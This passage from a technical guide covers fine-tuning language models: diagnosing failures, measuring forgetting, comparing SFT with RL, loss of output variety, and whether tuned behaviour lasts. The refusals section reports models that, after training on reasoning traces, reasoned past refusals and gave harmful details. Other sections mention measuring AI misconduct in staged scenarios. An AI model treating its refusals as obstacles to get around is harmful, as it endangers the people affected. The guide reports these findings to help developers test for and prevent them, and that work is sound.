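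- **Missing knowledge.** The starting model lacks facts that the response relies on. Continued pretraining on a mixture of 20 percent relevant documents and 80 percent general text, followed by the same SFT, raised accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests by 9 to 14 points. Extra epochs of SFT alone helped only slightly.
- **Conflicting beliefs.** The starting model confidently prefers a different answer. Continued pretraining on documents that support the right one added 1.6 to 2.8 points.
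- **Contradictory demonstrations.** Similar prompts have incompatible responses. Removing the wrong ones and placing the remaining conflicts in separate batches added 2.5 to 2.9 points.
- **Training order.** When data sets follow one another, the model loses some of what it learned first. Shuffling the data and giving extra weight to subsets whose scores were falling added 1.2 to 1.5 points.
- **Too little training.** Rare or complicated examples need more updates. Adding epochs until the validation loss stopped improving added about 1.9 points.

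These gains are in overall accuracy, so they don't show that each remedy fixed the examples that had failed. Putting contradictory demonstrations in separate batches doesn't stop the model from splitting its probability between two responses to the same prompt. The developer has to decide which response is right and rewrite the other, or add to the prompt the missing detail that explains why the responses differ.

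Stopping when the validation loss rises worked well enough in Xue and colleagues' tests, but it would have ended Kopiczko and colleagues' runs on long reasoning traces too early. The table lists these diagnoses and the signs of too much or too little training.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Scores outside the target task fall early and responses get longer | Too little training on long traces | Continue for several epochs and check that responses shorten and scores recover |
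| Scores don't recover after several epochs | Poor demonstrations or a weak starting model | Inspect the demonstrations, then try a stronger model |
| Many responses hit the token limit | The model hasn't learned to finish | Check that the demonstrations end properly, then repeat a smaller set more often |
| Scores fall broadly, including on the target task, and responses lengthen again | Overtraining | Return to an earlier checkpoint and use a lower or decaying learning rate |
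| Validation loss rises but sampled answers improve | Growing confidence in different wording | Choose checkpoints by scoring sampled answers |
| The target task improves but a finished assistant loses other abilities | Learning rate too high | Search lower rates, and mix in replay from the start |
| Training loss falls but behaviour doesn't change | The decisive token is still improbable | Check its rank, use the standard loss and train longer |
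| Average results are good but a few training examples fail badly | The average hides rare cases | Add demonstrations of those cases or set per-example limits |
| The starting model never knew a fact the response needs | Missing knowledge | Teach the fact through documents before SFT |
| The starting model confidently gives another answer | Conflict with pretraining | Verify the demonstration, then add documents that support it |
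| Similar training prompts have incompatible responses | Contradictory demonstrations | Settle the policy and rewrite the responses |
| Failures cluster in the data the model saw first | Training order | Shuffle all the data together |
| Rare or complicated examples fail | Too few updates on them | Add epochs or more examples of that kind |

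## Measuring what else changed and whether the change lasts

A refund assistant that asks for the order number in 195 of 200 test requests may still be a worse product than the original model. It may reason less well, refuse fewer dangerous requests, or lose the new behavior the next time someone trains it. The developer can use the tests below to check for these problems before accepting the model.

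| Test | How to run it | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour in familiar situations | Use held-out requests of the kinds in the training data | The tuned model doesn't beat the starting model with its best prompt |
| Target behaviour in new situations | Use reserved channels or languages, requests from other people, and prompts that tell rival rules apart | The score falls sharply, or the behaviour appears where nobody wants it |
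| Unrelated abilities | Give both models the same questions, including some that need long reasoning | Many answers change from right to wrong, even if the average holds up |
| Refusals | Use harmful requests, and harmless ones with alarming wording | The model complies with more of the harmful requests or refuses more of the harmless ones |
| Variety | Draw many samples per prompt | Samples repeat one wording or approach, and extra samples rarely solve new problems |
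| Durability | Train a copy further on harmless data, then repeat the first two tests | The behaviour drifts back towards the starting model's |

### Comparing the two models fairly

Giving both models the same prompts makes small differences easier to detect. If $b$ of $n$ prompts improve and $c$ get worse, the change in the pass rate is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

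Suppose a model is tested on the same 200 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and 30 prompts change from fail to pass while 12 change from pass to fail. The gain is 9 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Using a separate set of 200 prompts for each test would give a standard error of about 5 points at pass rates near 50 percent.

Both models should also be tested with the same software and grader on the same day. When de la Fuente and Conmy measured misconduct in staged scenarios, a gap of 8.3 points between two models shrank to 0.2 points once they tested both in one session. Their first grader, GPT-4.1, reported about twice as many murders as it should have. Its error also differed between models, so it could have changed which training method looked best. Their final software reports no score if any call to the grader fails, because counting a missing grade as good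 behaviour would make the model look better than it is.

A damaged model tends to leave its answers to harder questions unfinished, so its accuracy on the questions it finishes looks too high. A fair comparison uses the starting model's accuracy on those same questions.

### Counting losses question by question

An average score can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers offset the lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the answers to each question before and after training. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. If accuracy on a test falls from 80 to 70 percent, for example, the model may have gone from right to wrong on 14 percent of the questions and from wrong to right on 4 percent.

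In multiple-choice tests, some of the lost answers were only lucky guesses. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, Harmon and colleagues subtract the losses that guessing would produce:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

With four options, the correction in the example is 0.067 × 0.30, or 2 percent, which leaves 12 percent. The formula assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options. It doesn't remove all the randomness of sampling, so it helps to run the starting model twice and see how many answers change without training.

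A model that gives a wrong answer after training may still have the knowledge needed to answer correctly. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code replied to multiple-choice questions with a number instead of a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Developers can read a sample of the answers that were right before training and are now wrong to see whether they need to repair an ability or a format.

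### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with RL on language models and on models that control robots. The two methods reached similar performance on the new task, but RL preserved earlier abilities significantly better. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence between the tuned and starting models, measured on prompts from the new task, determines forgetting, and that the training method matters only indirectly. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across several versions of SFT and RL ($R^2 = 0.96$).

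Their explanation for RL's advantage is that many different models could solve a new task, and RL tends to find one close to the starting model. The simplest form of RL shows why. If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0, the update trains the model on its own correct samples. Let $C$ be the set of correct responses, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $q$ any distribution that produces only correct responses. Then

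$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\log \pi_0(C) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid C)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every $q$. The second is zero only when $q$ matches the starting model's own correct samples, so those samples are the nearest solution.

In the earlier four-token example, suppose that B and D, with probabilities 0.20 and 0.01, are both correct. The model's own correct samples would be 95 percent B and 5 percent D, and matching that distribution requires a divergence of 1.56 from the original model. Demonstrations that always use D are just as correct, but matching them requires a divergence of 4.61. SFT trains the model to match whatever demonstrations it is given, and a teacher has no reason to prefer answers that are already likely under the student model.

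If that were the whole explanation, SFT on the starting model's own correct answers should cause as little forgetting as RL, because it also trains the model toward the nearest solution.

### Fresh samples from the model being trained

Chen, Razin and colleagues tested that case in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). (This is a different Chen from those behind the coverage and replay studies.) They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following (IFEval), academic knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown. They then measured the average drop across the tasks each model hadn't been trained on, competition mathematics and two safety tests. For ordinary SFT, they used only correct responses written by a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table compares the drops from ordinary SFT and GRPO in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

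| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

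GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, learned less than GRPO but still forgot far less than SFT. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data, which is text the model itself generates as training proceeds.

Training on the starting model's own answers didn't prevent forgetting. The smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on correct MMLU answers it had written beforehand, more than the 28.9 it lost with the larger model's answers. But when Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT matched or beat its usual accuracy on the target task, with mild forgetting or none. A plausible reason for the difference is that a fixed set of answers stops matching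 what the model would write as it changes, and repeated training fits those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

These losses seem to conflict with the earlier finding that training a model on its own answers does little harm, but the learning rate probably explains part of the difference. The smaller models trained at a rate of 0.0001, twenty times the rate for the larger ones. A lower rate reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the target task.

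Chen and colleagues illustrate how RL can forget less than SFT with a toy model whose probability forms two humps, one for old abilities and one near the new task. SFT took probability from the old hump to cover the new target, while RL moved the second hump to the target and left the first nearly intact. With a single hump, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. RL also began to forget when the target was far away. Its protection of old abilities therefore depends on the starting model already doing something close to what the developer wants.

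*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a matching theoretical result for replay. In a model with one old and one new behaviour, SFT on new examples alone reaches its optimum when the old behaviour's probability is zero. If old samples make up a share $\lambda$ of the data, the old behaviour's probability at the optimum is exactly $\lambda$. The comparison with RL is less even because the paper gives RL a target that already includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) warns that conclusions about forgetting depend on the choice of target as well as the training method.

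### KL divergence as a warning sign

KL divergence on new-task prompts is convenient to measure because it requires no tests of old abilities, but later results make it look much less reliable than the earlier $R^2$ of 0.96 did. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with two small models, the correlation between this divergence and forgetting was 0.52, equivalent to an $R^2$ of about 0.27. The smallest Llama model diverged more after training on the larger model's MMLU answers than after training on its own (48.4 against 39.3), but it forgot less.

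Pooling the tasks probably weakens that correlation. The SFT runs had divergences of 3 to 61 on IFEval and MMLU but about 800 to 1,250 on Countdown, and a higher divergence on one task than on another doesn't necessarily mean more forgetting. Within every task, GRPO had by far the lowest divergence and the least forgetting.

Other studies also found exceptions. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one data set but often a negative one on another, with each correlation based on only six training runs. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), divergence tracked forgetting when the researchers trained by making random changes to the weights and keeping the helpful ones, but not when they used GRPO. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026)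 compared SFT and RL on science questions in a model with 3 billion weights. SFT learned faster but disrupted more of the attention heads that supported earlier abilities, and output divergence didn't fully predict forgetting.

One reason for the exceptions is that the divergence is measured on prompts from the new task rather than the old one. A model can change greatly on refund requests and stay the same on chemistry, or the reverse. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the divergence on an old task's prompts sets an upper bound on how far performance on that task can fall. Keeping the divergence low on the new task therefore protects old abilities only if the two tasks' prompts are similar enough.

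A developer can check for other changes without an answer key. The starting model answers a few hundred general prompts, and the developer computes the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned models at each token of those answers, then takes the average. A low average is reassuring, while a high one needs a closer look because it may reflect a harmless change of style.

### Why released models forget less

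The losses of 30 points or more in the table are much larger than those in most released models. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training, on 12 public benchmarks with about 100 subtopics. They call forgetting low when it affects less than 10 percent of questions, moderate at 10 to 20 percent, and high at more than 20 percent.

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason caused similar forgetting but larger gains, especially in mathematics and logic. Training instruction-tuned models on small reasoning data sets such as LIMO and s1 changed little else. Larger models generally forgot less. Harmon and colleagues didn't separate SFT from RL in their analysis of reasoning because the patterns after each were so similar.

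These results are strong evidence that SFT doesn't inevitably ruin old abilities, but they don't show that it is harmless, since "moderate" can mean losing one answer in seven. The study also compares finished models whose developers chose different data and settings, and developers are less likely to release a model that training has badly damaged.

The exceptions suggest why laboratory results look worse. Models trained on a large but narrow set of programming solutions consistently forgot a lot, while the OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mixture, mostly showed low to moderate forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained on one task at a time, as a developer with a single product might, so a narrow fine-tune of a small assistant is closer to their experiments than to a large company's training pipeline. Averaging the tuned weights with the starting model's didn't reliably reduce forgetting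 in Harmon and colleagues' tests.

### When to use RL or on-policy distillation instead

On-policy distillation combines features of SFT and RL. The student writes a response and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes a test in which models fix bugs while changing as little code as possible. The author trained one teacher with SFT and another with RL, then distilled each into a student.

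| Model | Bugs fixed | Unneeded editing (lower is better) | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT teacher | 77.5% | 0.450 | 28.6% |
| RL teacher | 79.2% | 0.063 | 32.0% |
| Student of the SFT teacher | 80.0% | 0.059 | 29.7% |
| Student of the RL teacher | 78.7% | 0.055 | 31.4% |

The SFT teacher's student edited far more sparingly than its teacher on kinds of bugs that were not in the training data. It also scored 1.1 points higher in general programming, but so small a difference could easily be chance. The experiment is encouraging evidence that a developer can train a specialist with SFT and pass its skill on to a student with less damage, but it covers only one task.

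The case for RL is strongest when the target is narrow, the starting model has abilities worth keeping and already succeeds in some of its attempts, and an automatic check can score the answers. On-policy distillation suits similar cases where there is a good teacher model but no reliable way to score answers. It needs the teacher's token probabilities, which a developer may not have for a commercial model.

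SFT remains the better starting point when the model almost never produces the wanted response, because RL then has almost nothing to reinforce. SFT is also reasonable if the tests show little forgetting, since the alternatives use more computation. If forgetting is a problem, the developer can first lower the learning rate, mix in replay data, or have the current model write new answers before each epoch and keep the ones that pass the scoring rule.

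### Refusals can weaken after harmless training

A developer who trains a model only on mathematics still has reason to test whether it refuses harmful requests. Training on mathematical reasoning traces made models comply with such requests much more often (see the section on data quality). Training on the same final solutions without the traces had a much smaller effect, so the mathematical content can't account for most of the increase.

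Ren and colleagues saw this in all three base models they tested on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4.1 graded the responses, and a request counted as successful only if its response got the highest harmfulness score.

Before training, the models often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, they tended to begin with warnings, reason their way towards helping, and then give harmful details with caveats. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the persistence the models learned from the traces, which leads them to treat a refusal as one more obstacle to get around.

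Across checkpoints of the models trained on traces, the share of responses containing such excuses rose and fell with the share of successful harmful requests (correlation 0.98). Models trained without traces showed no such relationship. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because both quantities could depend on how far training had progressed. The traces also made responses longer, which gave any phrase more chances to appear. A direct test would remove the persistence from the traces but keep their length.

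The starting models had no safety training, so the size of the effect may differ in a finished assistant. The developer should run the refusal tests with the settings customers will use, including any reasoning mode, and grade the final answer separately from the reasoning. A response shouldn't count as a refusal just because it opens with a warning. The number of prompts also matters, because a model with a true failure rate of about 1 percent could still show no failures in 300 independent requests.

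### How SFT narrows a model's outputs

A loss of variety is easy to overlook because each response can still be good on its own. Suppose a model divides its probability evenly among ten ways to open a story. Ten samples will contain an average of 6.5 different openings. If training raises one opening to 91 percent and leaves the others at 1 percent each, ten samples will contain an average of 1.9.

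SFT can make a model's responses less varied, even though its loss rewards matching the frequencies in the data. Most prompts appear with just one response, so the loss penalizes any probability the model gives to other good responses. The demonstrations are also much less varied than the pretraining text.

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) measured the effect by training models on Alpaca with a memory-saving form of LoRA. They scored how much the wording of responses to the same prompt overlapped, from 0 to 100, and had a language model grade quality from 0 to 5. The table shows results for three base models on short instructions. The last column gives results for training with the researchers' own loss, TOFU.

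| Model | Overlap and quality before SFT | After standard SFT | After SFT with TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 12.7, 3.8 | 44.5, 4.2 | 21.2, 4.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.9, 3.8 | 45.0, 4.3 | 21.3, 4.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.4, 2.6 | 35.9, 3.8 | 16.1, 3.5 |

Standard SFT increased overlap about threefold or more. Some of the lost variety was probably bad writing, because quality rose at the same time. Overlapping words can also reflect a shared format instead of shared ideas. Another loss function in the study reduced overlap below the starting models' level, but quality fell to around 2, so a variety score means little without a quality score.

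Klypa and Cherednichenko blame two processes. The model neglects rare patterns in the demonstrations, and it forgets alternatives from pretraining. TOFU addresses the second by computing the loss on a sharpened version of the model's probabilities, which reduces the pressure to become overconfident. It addresses the first by multiplying the gradient for a demonstrated token of probability $p$ by

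$$g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a token's weight is 1.07 at a probability of 0.01, 1.22 at 0.1 and 0.03 at 0.9. This weighting is nearly the reverse of dynamic fine-tuning, which gives improbable tokens less weight. It is a poor choice when the rare tokens in the demonstrations are mostly mistakes.

Variety also affects problem solving. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0 percent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems at least once in several attempts after training with TOFU, compared with 81.7 percent after standard SFT. However, its average success rate per attempt was lower, at 46.8 percent compared with 60.1 percent. This tradeoff suits a developer who can check many answers and keep a correct one, or who plans to use RL next, but it is bad for an assistant that answers once.

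### Training a model to vary its solutions

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, increased variety by changing the data instead of the loss. For each programming problem, the model writes five solutions in turn, each time seeing its earlier attempts and having to produce something different. The researchers then remove those attempts from the prompt and train the model on each solution as an ordinary answer to the problem, without checking whether it is correct.

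Pass@100 is the chance that at least one of 100 samples solves a problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half. Its pass@100 on HumanEval+ was 0.888 before training and 0.956 afterwards. On MBPP+ it gained 13 points and reached 0.881, and on the data-science problems of DS-1000 it gained about 17 points and reached 0.696. The held-out half of HumanEval+ has only 82 problems, so the gain there amounts to between five and six problems. The gain on DS-1000 is more convincing, at about 86 problems out of 500.

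The main experiment trained and tested on the same problems. A control model was trained on five of its own solutions to each problem, written using a prompt that asked for variety but did not include its earlier attempts. Its pass@100 changed by 0.7, 1.8 and −3.4 points on the three benchmarks, compared with gains of 10.8, 12.5 and 12.4 points for the new method. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model its earlier attempts, not just from asking for variety. The new method's programs also differed more in structure, not only in details such as variable names.

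The new method lowered the success rate for a single attempt from 75.7 to 73.5 percent on HumanEval+ and from 35.7 to 29.3 percent on DS-1000. Across nine models, those whose solutions varied least beforehand tended to gain most, and some whose solutions already varied got worse. Raising the starting model's temperature is easier to try first. At the best temperature, that model scored 0.910 on HumanEval+, compared with 0.960 for the new method in the main experiment, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. All the tests involved programming, so the method's value for other kinds of writing is unknown.

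The shop may want repetitive wording from its refund assistant, so the developer should decide how much variety the product needs before treating a loss of variety as a fault.

### Whether the behaviour survives later training

A model that passes every test may still go through another round of training, perhaps by a different team. That training can erase the new behaviour, as it can any ability the model already has. Researchers call this wash-out.

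De la Fuente and Conmy tested it on the two released versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned a philosophy of impermanence from Claude's responses. One had first trained on synthetic documents about the intended values. Both then received the same further training on general requests that the original Qwen model had answered, with nothing in the data that opposed the philosophy. The researchers measured how much of the original improvement disappeared:

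$$\text{share erased} = \frac{m_{\text{later}} - m_{\text{tuned}}}{m_{\text{start}} - m_{\text{tuned}}}$$

Each $m$ is a rate of misconduct. If fine-tuning cuts the rate from 40 to 15 percent and later training raises it to 37 percent, the later training has erased 88 percent of the reduction.

The version without documents reached that figure at its worst point, compared with 39 percent for the version that trained on documents first. Each figure comes from a single run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size. Both models' scores on graduate-level science questions recovered, so a developer who tracked only general ability would have concluded that the later training improved the models.

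The harmless data may have been unusually effective at erasing the behaviour. They consisted of the original model's own reasoning, so every example pulled the probabilities back towards that model's. Data from another writer might erase less of the behaviour, but could also damage other abilities.

The method of later training also mattered. Continuing to train the same LoRA correction erased more of the behaviour than merging the correction into the weights and training a new one, or training all the weights at a low learning rate. Most of these comparisons also used single runs. None of the experiments tested whether the behaviour would survive later RL.

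The durability test should therefore imitate the training that the model is likely to receive, using the same method and similar data. It should include intermediate checkpoints, because the worst result may come before the end of training. If the behaviour fades, the developer can put document training before the demonstrations next time, or include some of the demonstrations in the later training mixture. The second option uses replay to preserve the new behaviour, but it needs its own test. The developer should also repeat the refusal tests after every later round of training.
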